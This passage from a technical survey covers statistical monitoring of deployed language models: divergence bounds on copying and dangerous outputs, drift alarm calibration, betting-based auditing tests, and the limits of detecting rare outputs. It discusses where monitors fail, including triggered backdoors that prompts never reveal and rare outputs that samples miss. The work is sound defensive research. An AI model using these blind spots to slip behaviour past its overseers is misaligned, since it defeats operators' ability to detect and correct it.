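Here E is the event that the output is substantially similar to the protected work. The base is 2 because the divergence is in bits. A safe model would normally reproduce a long passage only by a very unlikely coincidence, so k can be fairly large. If the safe model reproduces the passage with probability 2^(−500), a model with k = 100 does so with probability at most 2^(−400). The same k would be useless for the dangerous answer, because 20 bits are already enough to make a one-in-a-million event almost certain.

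Vyas and colleagues also allow KL divergence, but only with an extra condition. The log ratio must be concentrated, meaning that it stays within a fraction ε of its average except with probability δ. The bound then becomes

P(E) ≤ 2^((1+ε)k) Q(E) + δ

The δ covers outputs whose ratios are far above average. In the earlier example of an answer whose probability rose from one in a million to one in a thousand, the average log ratio is 0.0059 nats, but the dangerous answer's log ratio is 6.9. With ε = 1.2, the condition holds for everything except that answer, so δ is 0.001. The bound is correct, but δ makes up nearly all of it. Showing that an output is still as rare as one in a million therefore requires already knowing that large ratios are about that rare.

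One way to build such a model is to split the training data so that each protected work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. The combined model gives each output the lower of its two probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. A passage that only one model has memorised therefore stays unlikely. The divergence of order infinity is at most −log₂(1 − TV) bits, where TV is the total variation between the two models' outputs for a given prompt. If the total variation is 0.5, the bound is 1 bit.

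The guarantee covers one reply to one prompt. Over 100 independent replies, 0.1 nats per reply adds up to 10 nats, and an event that depends on all 100 can become 22,000 times more likely. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that, because of this accumulation, near access-freeness can fail to prevent copying. However small k is, a model can keep every answer within k bits of random coin flips and still let a user recover the whole training set by asking enough questions.

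Cohen also shows that the construction with two half-datasets can fail on a single prompt. If the prompt describes a protected work's ideas without quoting it, the model can return the work word for word. On such a prompt, the two underlying models may share almost no outputs, so the divergence formula gives no useful limit.

Even a valid bound doesn't settle a particular copyright dispute. *Probabilistic Analysis of Copyright Disputes and Generative AI Safety* (2024) warns that a low overall rate of similar outputs doesn't show how similar one specific output is to the original work.

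### A limit at every token

*Anchored Decoding*, by He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), applies near access-freeness as a language model generates text. It combines a "risky" model, whose training data may include copyrighted text, with a weaker safe model trained only on public-domain or openly licensed text. At each token, the method computes the distribution closest to the risky model's that is within a set KL divergence of the safe model's. This distribution is a weighted geometric mean of the two models' distributions.

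The limits for single tokens add up to a limit for the whole reply. The method carries any unused allowance over to later tokens, and it starts with a smaller allowance if the risky model seems to have memorised the prompt. He and colleagues found that copying tends to begin early in a reply.

One experiment anchored Llama 3.1 70B to TinyComma, a safe model with 1.8 billion parameters, and measured copying from 16 novels. Among settings that removed at least 75% of the difference in copying between the two models, the best scores were 0.53 for factual accuracy and 4.02 out of 5 for fluency. TinyComma alone scored 0.09 for accuracy and 3.0 for fluency. The combined system was about 1.1 times slower than Llama alone.

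The formal guarantee is weaker than these results might suggest. A 200-token reply with an allowance of 0.1 nats per token has a total allowance of 20 nats. If the safe model would produce a passage with probability e^(−200), a KL limit of 20 nats on the whole reply would by itself allow that passage to appear about 10% of the time. The per-token limits rule out many of the ways this could happen, but the theorem covers only the total. The evidence that the method reduces copying therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

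He and colleagues also tested a version that uses the divergence of order infinity. With the same total of 20 nats, the probability of the passage could be at most e^(−180). This version had a better trade-off between copying and fluency than the KL version, but it was less factually accurate.

### The price of a high order

The large ratios that dominate a high-order divergence may belong to harmless outputs. Suppose a support assistant starts to mention a new product whose name had a probability of 10⁻⁹ under the reference and now has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The divergence of order infinity is then at least 11.5 nats. For a dangerous answer with a reference probability of one in a million, the event bound now allows a probability of 10%, even if the answer's actual probability hasn't changed.

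As the previous section showed, widening a normal distribution can also make high-order divergences infinite. If the distribution becomes just 10% wider, the KL divergence is only about 0.01 nats, but the divergence is infinite at every order from about 5.8 upwards. An operator who required a finite divergence at order 10 would have to reject this change, even if it were harmless.

A lower order avoids some of these problems but gives weaker limits. Another option is to ignore a small share δ of the deployed outputs and add δ to the bound, as in near access-freeness with KL divergence. To ignore the product name, δ would have to be at least 10⁻⁴, and the dangerous answer could then become 100 times more likely without breaking the bound.

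The operator can also sort outputs into groups before computing the divergence. If mentions of the new product share a group with other harmless answers, they no longer produce a huge ratio. The event bound then applies only to events made up of whole groups, so it gives no protection against a dangerous answer the operator mistakenly put in the harmless group.

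## How is a measured divergence turned into an alarm?

The limits in the previous section assumed that the operator knows the divergence exactly. With samples, the operator has only a plug-in estimate, which is rarely zero even without drift. Observed frequencies differ slightly from the reference probabilities by chance, and a divergence is positive whichever way they differ, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. If a fair coin lands heads 53 times in 100 tosses, the estimated KL divergence from a fair coin is 0.0018 nats, and 47 heads give the same value. The estimate is zero only with exactly 50 heads, which happens 8% of the time.

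An alarm threshold must be higher than most of the divergence values that chance alone produces. How much higher depends on the divergence formula, the number of categories, the amount of data and the false-alarm rate the operator will accept.

### When the reference probabilities are known

Suppose that outputs fall into r fixed categories with known reference probabilities, and that the operator collects m independent new outputs. For small drift, as shown earlier, the Rényi divergence of order α is about α/2 times the chi-square divergence. Chance differences are small when m is large, so the same approximation applies to them. Multiplying the estimate by 2m/α then removes the effect of the order:

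2mD_α/α ≈ Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

The right-hand side is Pearson's statistic, the standard measure of how badly a set of counts fits a set of probabilities. Without drift, a category with reference probability Q(x) contributes 1 − Q(x) on average, so the sum averages r − 1. As m grows, the sum's distribution approaches the chi-square distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom, which is that of a sum of r − 1 squared independent standard normal variables. There are r − 1 degrees of freedom because the counts must add up to m, so the last count follows from the others. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) proves the result for KL divergence and gives the rescaling for other Rényi orders.

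Without drift, the estimate averages about α(r − 1)/(2m). For the support assistant, with three categories and 1,000 replies, that is 0.001 nats at order 1 and 0.002 at order 2. A chi-square variable with two degrees of freedom has a 5% chance of exceeding 5.99. Multiplying 5.99 by α/(2m) gives the thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate, which are 0.0030 nats at order 1 and 0.0060 at order 2. The drift in the earlier example, 0.063 nats at order 1, is far above the order 1 threshold.

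The chi-square law is unreliable when some categories are very rare. A common rule is that every category should have an expected count of at least 5. Suppose an output has a reference probability of 1 in 10,000, all other outputs form a second category, and the operator checks 1,000 replies. The expected count of the rare output is 0.1. With thresholds meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate, a single occurrence sets off the order-2 alarm, and this happens by chance 9.5% of the time. The KL alarm needs two occurrences, which happens by chance 0.5% of the time.

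### A worked example with five prompt categories

Ba illustrates the method with a language model that sorts a bank's incoming prompts into five categories. The reference comes from 20,000 earlier prompts, and Ba treats it as exact. The new sample has 3,000 prompts.

| Category | Reference Q | Observed P | Ratio P/Q | Contribution to Pearson's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance inquiry | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 270.0 |
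| Transaction | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 37.5 |
| Dispute | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 13.5 |
| Information | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 121.5 |
| Other | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 128.0 |

The KL divergence is

0.1880 + 0.0558 − 0.0276 − 0.0658 − 0.0534 = 0.097 nats

Ba mistakenly reports 0.028 nats. Ba's test statistic for the same data, 582, corresponds to 0.097 nats. Ba correctly reports the order-2 divergence as ln 1.1902, or 0.174 nats.

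With five categories and a 5% false-alarm rate, the chi-square threshold is 9.49. The calibrated statistics are

order 1: 2 × 3,000 × 0.0970 = 582

order 2: 2 × 3,000 × 0.1741 / 2 = 522

The raw divergence is larger at order 2, mainly because order 2 roughly doubles the value of any modest drift. Calibration removes this doubling, and the calibrated statistic is larger at order 1. Ba attributes the larger raw value to order 2's emphasis on the small categories, where the drift is concentrated. But the three categories that shrank have ratios below 1, and order 2 gives those less weight than order 1 does. Pearson's statistic for the same data is 570.5, between the two calibrated statistics.

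Either statistic would trigger an alarm, so the choice of order makes no practical difference here. In a separate simulation, Ba finds an advantage for order 2 when a rare category drifts. About 50 prompts with the same proportions would have been enough to cross the threshold. The last column of the table helps the operator decide where to look first, since balance inquiries account for almost half of the total.

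### The Population Stability Index

Banks have monitored drift in this way for decades. A credit scorecard predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan, and the bank regularly checks whether current applicants still resemble those it used to build the scorecard. The usual measure is the Population Stability Index, or PSI:

PSI = Σ (P(x) − Q(x)) ln(P(x)/Q(x)) = KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P)

The support assistant's population stability index is 0.0629 + 0.0439, or 0.107. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the index's name and customary cut-offs to a 1994 work by Lewis. The bank does nothing if the index is below 0.10, investigates if it is between 0.10 and 0.25, and may have to rebuild the model if it is above 0.25. According to *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018), a high value can lead to an internal investigation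 or an audit by the Federal Reserve.

These cut-offs ignore the amount of data. When the reference is known, m × PSI follows the same chi-square law as before. When the reference is itself a sample of n outputs, it adds its own chance variation, and the statistic becomes

nm/(n + m) × PSI

For 10 categories, a value drawn from the chi-square distribution exceeds 16.92 5% of the time, so the calibrated cut-off is 16.92 × (1/n + 1/m). The table lists this cut-off alongside the false-alarm rates that the same distribution gives for the customary cut-offs.

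| Samples on each side | Calibrated cut-off (5% false alarms) | False-alarm rate with cut-off 0.10 | False-alarm rate with cut-off 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.34 | 83% | 19% |
| 500 | 0.068 | 0.3% | almost 0 |
| 50,000 | 0.00068 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

It is easy to mistakenly use the formula for a known reference when the reference is also a sample. Ba calculates that with five categories and samples of equal size, this mistake raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 32%.

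Potgieter and colleagues compared simulated samples with a known reference distribution of 10 equally likely categories. Without any drift, 23.6% of samples of 50 had a PSI of at least 0.25. When they simulated a real shift with a true PSI of 0.1, 55% of samples of 50 reached the 0.25 cut-off, compared with 0.03% of samples of 500. They present the 0.03% as a failure to detect drift, but an accurate estimate of 0.1 should stay below 0.25. A fixed cut-off can be a reasonable judgement about how large a shift the bank will accept, but it doesn't control the false-alarm rate.

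Ba gives the PSI of the prompt example as 0.061 and concludes that the shift would count as "little change" under the customary cut-offs. With the corrected numbers, the PSI is 0.201, which is high enough to require an investigation. Another of Ba's examples better supports the point that these cut-offs can miss a shift. A banking chatbot receives 5,000 requests in each of two weeks, and balance inquiries rise from 25% to 33%. The PSI is only 0.036, but the calibrated statistic is about 91, far above the threshold of 9.49.

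PSI also becomes infinite when a category is empty on one side. Potgieter and colleagues define PSI to leave out categories that are empty in the new sample, so a category that vanishes adds nothing to the index. Ba recommends Jensen-Shannon divergence when some categories are small, because it stays finite. When the reference is known, the calibrated statistic is 8m times the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

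### Thresholds from simulation and shuffling

An operator who knows the reference probabilities can also find the threshold by simulation, without relying on the chi-square law. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives a method that works for any divergence. A computer draws m outputs from the reference, calculates the divergence of their frequencies from the reference, and repeats this many times. The threshold is the value that only 5% of the simulated divergences exceed. Because the simulation uses the actual sample size and probabilities, it accounts for small expected counts. With very rare outputs, however, the possible values of the divergence may be so few that no threshold gives a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%.

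When the reference is only a sample, a permutation test does a similar job. The operator computes the divergence between the two samples, pools all the outputs, and shuffles them at random into two new groups of the original sizes. The divergence between the new groups shows what chance can produce. After, say, 999 shuffles, the p-value is

(1 + number of shuffles with a divergence at least as large as the observed one) / 1,000

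Raising an alarm only when the p-value is 5% or less keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. This is because, if there is no drift, the real division into reference and deployed outputs is one of many equally likely divisions, so it is no more likely than the others to give an unusually large divergence.

The test works even when the estimate is infinite. Suppose 1,000 reference replies contain no refund promises, and 1,000 deployed replies contain five. The plug-in KL divergence is then infinite. A shuffle gives an infinite value only if all five promises land in the deployed group, which happens in about 3.1% of shuffles, so the p-value is about 0.031 and the alarm goes off. If there were only one promise, half of the shuffles would give an infinite value, and the alarm would not go off.

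The shuffling has to account for how the operator collected the data. Replies from the same conversation tend to resemble each other, so the operator should move each conversation as a unit. If both models answered the same prompts, the operator should swap replies only within each prompt. Otherwise, the variation between shuffled groups won't match what chance would produce.

### Alarms about trivial changes

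A well-calibrated test can still raise alarms about changes that nobody cares about, because with enough data it will detect any difference, however small. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among a bank's clients rises from 50% to 50.5%, with 100,000 clients in each sample. They use a standard test that treats the older sample as exact, and get a p-value of 0.15%. Allowing for chance variation in that sample raises the p-value to about 2.5%, which is still below 5%.

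One remedy is to report the size of the change alongside the test result. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest using the overlap, which is the sum of the smaller of the two probabilities in each category and equals 1 minus the total variation. Here the overlap is 99.5%, and a larger sample would only make that figure more precise.

Another remedy is to test whether the change exceeds a tolerance. In Potgieter and colleagues' method, the operator chooses the largest acceptable change in any category's probability. The threshold comes from the version of the chi-square distribution that applies when a shift of that size has occurred. If the tolerance is 2 percentage points, the most serious alarm has a false-alarm rate of about 5% even when every category's probability has changed by the full 2 points.

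However, their recommended way of choosing the tolerance partly defeats its purpose. They set it at a multiple of the standard error (the typical chance error in an observed proportion), so it shrinks as the sample grows. In their banking examples, the tolerance is about 4 percentage points for 50 borrowers in 5 categories but only 0.15 points for 10,000 borrowers in 20 categories. A bank that wants to ignore trivial changes should instead base the tolerance on the size of change that matters to its business, then check whether it has enough data to test against that tolerance.

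### Many features at once

An operator may monitor dozens of features, such as the topic, length, language and tone of replies. If 50 independent tests each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With a permitted rate of 5% and 50 tests, a test raises an alarm only if its p-value is at most 0.001. This keeps the probability of any false alarm at or below 5%, even if the features are related, but makes each test less likely to detect a real shift.

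The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of alarms that are false. The operator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than its position in the list times 0.05/50. The feature with that p-value and all features before it trigger alarms. The limit on the false discovery rate holds when the tests are independent and under some forms of dependence.

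In Ba's example with 50 groups of prompts, the ten smallest p-values are 3 × 10⁻¹², 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, 2 × 10⁻⁸, 5 × 10⁻⁶, 0.0001, 0.002, 0.008, 0.012, 0.031 and 0.048. Without correction, all ten trigger alarms. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps six of them because the sixth value, 0.002, is below its limit of 0.006, while the seventh, 0.008, is above its limit of 0.007. Bonferroni keeps five. Ba says Bonferroni would keep only one, which exaggerates the difference between the two methods.

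The right choice depends on what happens after an alarm. A few false alarms do little harm if each one only starts a quick manual review, but if any alarm takes the model offline, the operator will want to limit the chance of even one false alarm.

### Checking again and again

Repeating a test over time also makes false alarms more likely. Ba points out that weekly tests at a 5% false-alarm rate have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Adding each new batch to the old data and testing again raises the rate more slowly, because successive tests share data. For an average of normally distributed measurements, testing after each of ten equal batches raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 19%.

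Testing by betting lets the operator check for drift after every output and stop at any time. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that drift has occurred. If there is no drift, the bets must be fair or unfavorable, so that the bettor can't expect to make money. If the wealth grows large, that is evidence of drift.

The support assistant gives a simple example. Under the reference, 1% of replies contain an unauthorised refund promise, and the operator worries that the share has risen to 5%. The bettor's wealth is multiplied by 0.05/0.01 = 5 when a reply contains a promise, and by 0.95/0.99 = 0.96 when it doesn't. Without drift, the average multiplier is

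0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.9596 = 1

The operator raises an alarm if the wealth ever reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20 when the bets are fair or worse, so the false-alarm rate stays at or below 5% however often the operator checks. If three of the first 30 replies contain promises, the wealth is 5³ × 0.9596²⁷, or about 41, so the operator has already raised the alarm.

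If the true share is 5%, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of 0.041 per reply, which is the KL divergence between the two distributions when replies are sorted into "promise" and "no promise". The alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 20, a logarithm of 3.0, which takes between 73 and 112 replies on average. This is a range because a promise can carry the wealth well past 20.

Detection takes longer if the drift starts late, because the bettor's wealth usually shrinks while nothing is wrong. After 1,000 ordinary replies it is typically around 10⁻¹¹, and if the share of promises then rises to 5%, the bettor needs about 700 more replies to reach 20. One solution is to divide the initial wealth into 52 equal parts and start betting with a new part each week. A single part has to grow 1,040-fold (52 × 20) to raise the alarm, which takes about 170 to 210 replies, and the chance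 of a false alarm over the whole year is still at most 5%.

### A betting test for changes in behaviour

The bettor in this example knew what kind of drift to expect. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use a small neural network that learns how to bet. Their test works as follows:

1. The operator sends the same prompt to the baseline model and the current model.
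2. A scoring program gives each reply a number from 0 to 1, for example for how toxic it is.
3. The network, which has learned only from earlier scores, turns each score into a number between −½ and ½. It tries to give higher numbers to scores typical of the baseline model.
4. The wealth is multiplied by 1 plus the baseline reply's number minus the current reply's number.
5. If the wealth reaches 20, the test reports a change. Otherwise, the network trains on the new scores as well, and the test continues with the next prompt.

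If the two models' scores have the same distribution, the two numbers are equal on average and the average multiplier is 1. The bet is fair only because the network hasn't yet been trained on the scores used in the bet. A network trained on those scores could exploit their chance differences.

The test can also tolerate drift up to a distance ε. Richter and colleagues measure the distance between the two score distributions as the largest average difference that any network of the permitted kind could find in step 4. They divide each multiplier by e^ε. If the distance is at most ε, the average multiplier after this division is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never above 1, so the bettor can't expect to profit from drift within the tolerance.

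The first experiment used three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral) and removed their safety training by fine-tuning them on harmful answers. It compared the toxicity scores of ten versions of each model, saved during this fine-tuning, with those of the original. With up to 2,000 prompts and the tolerance set to zero, the test detected a change even in the Llama 3 versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs. It needed fewer prompts for versions that had changed more.

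Richter and colleagues also compared each original model with itself. They ran their betting test and, after every batch of 25 prompts, the conventional Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on all the data so far. The false-alarm rates for the three models were 4.2%, 0% and 0% with the betting test, and 8.3%, 0% and 8.3% with the conventional one. Each rate comes from only 24 runs, so in total the betting test raised one false alarm in 72 runs and the conventional test raised four. This comparison is much weaker evidence for the betting test than the mathematical argument is.

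In another experiment, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity, such as mathematics and translation. Average toxicity rose in all five versions. The most toxic version, trained on tasks that included describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than a model that others had deliberately made less likely to refuse requests. Richter's team set the tolerance at 0.0038, the estimated distance from changing only Llama 3's sampling settings. The test then detected all five versions in every run of up to 4,000 prompts.

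For translation, the tolerance was the change caused by adding worked examples to the prompt. The test almost always distinguished Llama 3 from Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, within 100 prompts. With larger versions of both models, it found no difference beyond the tolerance in ten runs of up to 600 prompts. Adding examples had a much larger effect on the larger Llama model, so the tolerance was more than eight times as wide.

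Choosing the tolerance is a weak point of the method, because the distance has to be estimated from samples. In one check, the estimates for two of the fine-tuned models kept rising as the researchers added prompts, up to the full set. A tolerance based on a small sample may therefore be too strict.

The test also detects only changes that affect the chosen score on the chosen prompts. Richter and colleagues note that it isn't designed to find backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger. If no prompt contains the trigger, the behaviour won't appear during the test, and adding more prompts of the same kind won't help.

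## Does a higher order find rare-output drift sooner when only samples are available?

When a dangerous answer goes from one in a million replies to one in a thousand, the divergence is 0.0059 nats at order 1 and 0.69 nats at order 2. Those values come from the true probabilities, so the larger value at order 2 doesn't guarantee earlier detection from samples. A monitor that has only samples can't respond to the answer until the deployed model produces it, and chance variation can greatly inflate high-order estimates.

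### Two kinds of reply

Suppose the operator sorts replies into "dangerous answer" and "anything else" and knows that dangerous answers have a reference probability of one in a million. Samples of 1,000 replies then differ only in how many dangerous answers they contain. The table gives the plug-in estimates in nats.

| Dangerous answers in 1,000 replies | Order 1/2 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
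| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 0.00094 | 0.0059 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.0019 | 0.013 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.0029 | 0.021 | 2.3 |

All three estimates rise with the count of dangerous answers, so a threshold on any of them is equivalent to a threshold on the count. An alarm at the first dangerous answer therefore has the same power and the same false-alarm rate, 0.1%, at every order. If the answer now has a probability of one in a thousand, 37% of samples of 1,000 replies contain none, and every order misses the drift in those samples. Collecting 3,000 replies reduces the chance of a miss to 5%.

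In the previous section, the order-2 alarm went off after one occurrence of a rare output and the KL alarm after two because the order-2 alarm had a higher false-alarm rate (9.5%, compared with 0.5% for KL). With the same false-alarm rate, they would have gone off at the same count.

Orders can differ slightly when an output is common enough that it could appear either less or more often than expected. If the operator expects 10 occurrences in 1,000 replies, finding 3 gives the same order-2 sum as finding 17. At order 1, finding 3 counts as much as finding 19 or 20. An order-2 alarm therefore responds a little more readily to surpluses, but an operator who cares only about surpluses can ignore shortfalls.

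### Thousands of rare outputs

The order can matter much more when there are many possible outputs, because each order gives different weights to sightings of different outputs.

Suppose a reference model gives one standard reply 95% of the time. The other 5% consists of 50,000 outputs with a probability of one in a million each. Without drift, 1,000 replies contain about 50 of these rare outputs, nearly always 50 different ones. Each has an observed frequency of one in a thousand, a thousand times its reference probability, so at order 2 it contributes

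(10⁻³)² / 10⁻⁶ = 1

to the sum inside the logarithm. The standard reply contributes about 0.95. The sum is therefore about 51, although the true value is 1, and the estimated divergence is 3.9 nats even though the model hasn't changed. In general, with r possible outputs and m samples, the order-2 sum averages 1 + (r − 1)/m without drift.

A calibrated threshold allows for this inflation, so detection depends on how far the drift moves an estimate compared with its usual chance variation. Suppose another output had a reference probability of one in a billion, and the model now gives it once in every thousand replies. The table shows the effect of seeing it once.

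| Order | Typical estimate without drift (nats) | Standard deviation without drift | Rise after one sighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.099 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 0.14 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 0.07 | 4.9 |

At order 2, the sighting adds 1,000 to a sum that usually lies between about 37 and 65, which triggers the alarm. At order 1, it raises the sum by only a third of the standard deviation, too little to stand out from the 50 or so rare outputs that appear anyway.

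In this case, a higher order finds the drift sooner. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and 1,000 replies, the order-2 test has a power of about 65%, compared with only about 10% for the KL test. The order-2 test misses the drift mainly in the 37% of samples that don't contain the new output. To reach a power of 50%, the order-2 test needs about 650 replies and the KL test about 10,000.

This advantage shrinks if many other outputs are equally rare. Suppose the reference model can also produce a million outputs, each with a probability of one in a billion. Together they make up one reply in a thousand, so an unchanged model produces at least one of them in 63% of samples of 1,000 replies. Seeing one is then only weak evidence of drift, and the operator has to raise the order-2 threshold to allow for about three of them, which reduces the power from 65% to about 35%.

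Most of the remaining power comes from samples in which the same output appears at least twice. One output that appears twice adds 4,000 to the order-2 sum, whereas two different outputs that appear once each add 2,000 in total. Without drift, the chance that any of the million outputs appears twice in 1,000 replies is about one in two million.

A first sighting is therefore strong evidence of drift only if all outputs at least as rare have a small total probability under the reference. With 1,000 replies and a 5% false-alarm rate, that total has to be below about 1 in 20,000. An operator who can identify these outputs in advance could group them into one category and count them. There would then be only two kinds of reply, so the order would again make no difference.

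Whole replies from a language model rarely meet this condition. If the model picks each of 50 tokens with a probability of about one half, the reply has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, and so does almost every other reply of that length. The operator has to sort the replies into meaningful groups before rarity can indicate drift.

The example also assumes that the operator knows the reference probabilities. Someone who can run the reference model can calculate them, but others may have only a sample of its replies. A reference sample of a million replies would almost certainly not contain the one-in-a-billion output, and it would lack about 37% of the one-in-a-million outputs. As a result, about 18 of every 1,000 replies from an unchanged model would be outputs missing from the reference sample.

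Every plug-in estimate of order 1 or above would then be infinite. The operator could keep the estimates finite by adding a small number to every count, but all missing outputs would get the same estimated reference probability, so no order could distinguish the truly new output from the other 18.

### When every category has plenty of observations

When every category contains many samples, high orders need more data to detect drift. In *On Bahadur Efficiency of Power Divergence Statistics*, Harremoës and Vajda (2010) compare orders by fixing a drift and a power, then asking how quickly the false-alarm rate falls as the sample grows. If one test needs twice as many samples as another for the same fall, its Bahadur efficiency is half as high. They prove that KL divergence is infinitely more efficient than any order above 1, meaning that the ratio of the samples the higher order needs to those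 KL divergence needs grows without limit as the number of categories increases.

Suppose 10,000 outputs are equally likely, and then half of them disappear while the other half become twice as likely. The Rényi divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, at every order. Without drift, the chance that a KL estimate reaches 0.69 nats falls roughly as e^(−0.69m), where m is the number of samples.

At order 2, the estimate reaches the same value, 0.69 nats, if a single output happens to make up 1% of the sample instead of 0.01%. This is also unlikely in a large sample, but its probability falls only as about e^(−0.037m). The order-2 test therefore needs about 19 times as many samples as the KL test to reduce its false-alarm rate equally, or about 117 times as many with a million outputs.

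Harremoës and Vajda find that, for orders up to 1, the required sample size is inversely proportional to the Rényi divergence of that order. Since the divergence never falls as the order rises, KL divergence, which has order 1, is at least as efficient as any divergence of lower order. In the example where half the outputs disappear, all orders above 0 and up to 1 are equally efficient.

These results rest on assumptions that exclude very rare outputs. Each of the r categories must have a reference probability of at least some fixed constant divided by r, and the average number of samples per category must grow without limit. The theorem for orders above 1 also requires a uniform reference and more data. For order 2, the sample size must be much larger than r^1.5 times the logarithm of the sample size. With 10,000 categories, that means far more than 17 million samples.

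The one-in-a-billion output breaks these assumptions, since an operator would expect it 0.000001 times in 1,000 replies. Harremoës and Vajda recommend high orders when the deployed distribution may give a noticeable probability to something negligible under the reference, and low orders when something that had a noticeable probability has become negligible. Their theorem doesn't conflict with the earlier example, because KL divergence is better at finding broad changes among categories with many samples, while high orders can be better at finding a few outputs that should almost never appear.

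Ba compares the orders in a simulation with five categories and two samples of 1,000 outputs each. When a drift of 0.02 nats affects all the categories, the KL test has a power of 0.681 and the order-2 test has a power of 0.683. This fits the earlier result that changing the order does little more than scale the divergence when drift is small.

In a second simulation, the drift is concentrated on a category with a reference probability of 5%, and order 2 does better:

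| Size of the drift (nats) | Power of the KL test | Power of the order-2 test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.156 | 0.312 |
| 0.05 | 0.512 | 0.784 |
| 0.10 | 0.937 | 0.994 |

Ba concludes that order 2 can have twice the power of KL divergence for drift in rare categories. But a category with a probability of 5% appears about 50 times in 1,000 outputs, so the simulation does not test outputs that a sample would usually miss.

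It is also unclear whether both tests were run on the same drift, because Ba gives a single size for each comparison without saying which divergence measures it. A drift of 0.02 nats at order 2 is only about half as large as one of 0.02 nats at order 1. If each test was run on a drift of 0.02 nats measured at its own order, the advantage of order 2 would be larger than the table shows.

The tests in this comparison also don't have a false-alarm rate of 5%. They divide the estimated divergence by its estimated standard error and raise an alarm if the result exceeds 1.96. Ba points out that this threshold isn't valid when there is no drift, because the standard error shrinks towards zero along with the divergence. For five well-filled categories, the actual false-alarm rate is about 0.4% at either order.

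The reported powers are also surprisingly low. Raising the rare category from 5% to about 10%, and shrinking the others in proportion, gives a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. For that change, Ba's power formula gives the KL test a power of at least 50%, while the reported power is 15.6%. A properly calibrated chi-square test would detect the change more than 90% of the time. The simulation is therefore weak evidence for order 2, even for moderately rare categories.

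Ba's advice on choosing an order also contradicts itself. For drift in rare categories, Ba recommends orders below 1 in the section on choosing a divergence and again in a later checklist. In the discussion of the simulation, Ba recommends orders above 1 and claims that this confirms the earlier advice. Ba does not distinguish between rare categories that grow and those that shrink, although the two cases call for opposite choices when the deployed distribution comes first in the divergence.

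### Large divergences that no fixed sample size can guarantee to find

*Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* (Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright, 2017) shows that no finite number of samples can guarantee that a test will detect any drift above a certain KL or chi-square divergence, even if the operator knows the reference exactly. The guarantee requires the test to distinguish "no drift" from "at least this much drift" with an error probability of at most one third in either case, for every possible pair of distributions.

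The reason is that a divergence can be large because of an output that the sample is unlikely to contain. Suppose someone proposes a test that uses 1,000 replies. Let the deployed model give a certain output with probability 1 in 100,000, so that 99% of samples don't contain it. If its reference probability is 10⁻¹⁰, the chi-square divergence is about

(10⁻⁵)² / 10⁻¹⁰ = 1

and the order-2 Rényi divergence is about 0.69 nats. An even smaller reference probability makes the divergence as large as one likes, but the samples look no different. Someone who proposes a larger sample faces the same problem with a rarer output.

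The argument also works for KL divergence, but the same output would need a reference probability of about 10⁻⁴³⁴³⁵ to produce a divergence of 1 nat. The problem is therefore much more serious in practice at order 2 than at order 1.

In the chi-square example, the divergence of order 1/2 is only about 0.00001 nats, and it would stay near that value however rare the output was under the reference. A large divergence of order 1/2 means that the difference between the two distributions is detectable from a reasonable number of samples, but a large divergence of order 1 or above does not guarantee this.

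Daskalakis and colleagues state this result for the Hellinger distance, H. The divergence of order 1/2 equals −2 ln(1 − H²). The table shows, up to constant factors, how the required number of samples grows with the number of possible outputs, r. The smallest total variation that the test has to detect is ε, and the smallest Hellinger distance is ε/√2.

| Measure of the drift | Samples needed if the reference is known | Samples needed if the reference is also a sample |
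|---|---|---|
| Total variation | √r / ε² | the larger of √r / ε² and r^(2/3) / ε^(4/3) |
| Hellinger distance | √r / ε² | the smaller of r^(3/4) / ε² and r^(2/3) / ε^(8/3) |
| KL or chi-square divergence | no finite number is enough | no finite number is enough |

The number of samples a test needs grows faster with the number of possible outputs when the reference probabilities are unknown. When ε is 0.1 and the number of possible outputs rises from 10,000 to a million, a test with a known reference needs 10 times as many samples. If the reference is itself a sample, a test for total variation needs about 22 times as many, and a test for the Hellinger distance needs about 32 times as many.

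These requirements cover the worst possible pair of distributions, and a particular reference can require far fewer samples. Daskalakis and colleagues note that if the reference is uniform, a number of samples proportional to √r is enough for KL divergence too. A uniform reference gives every output a probability of 1/r, so an output the sample misses can't make the divergence arbitrarily large.

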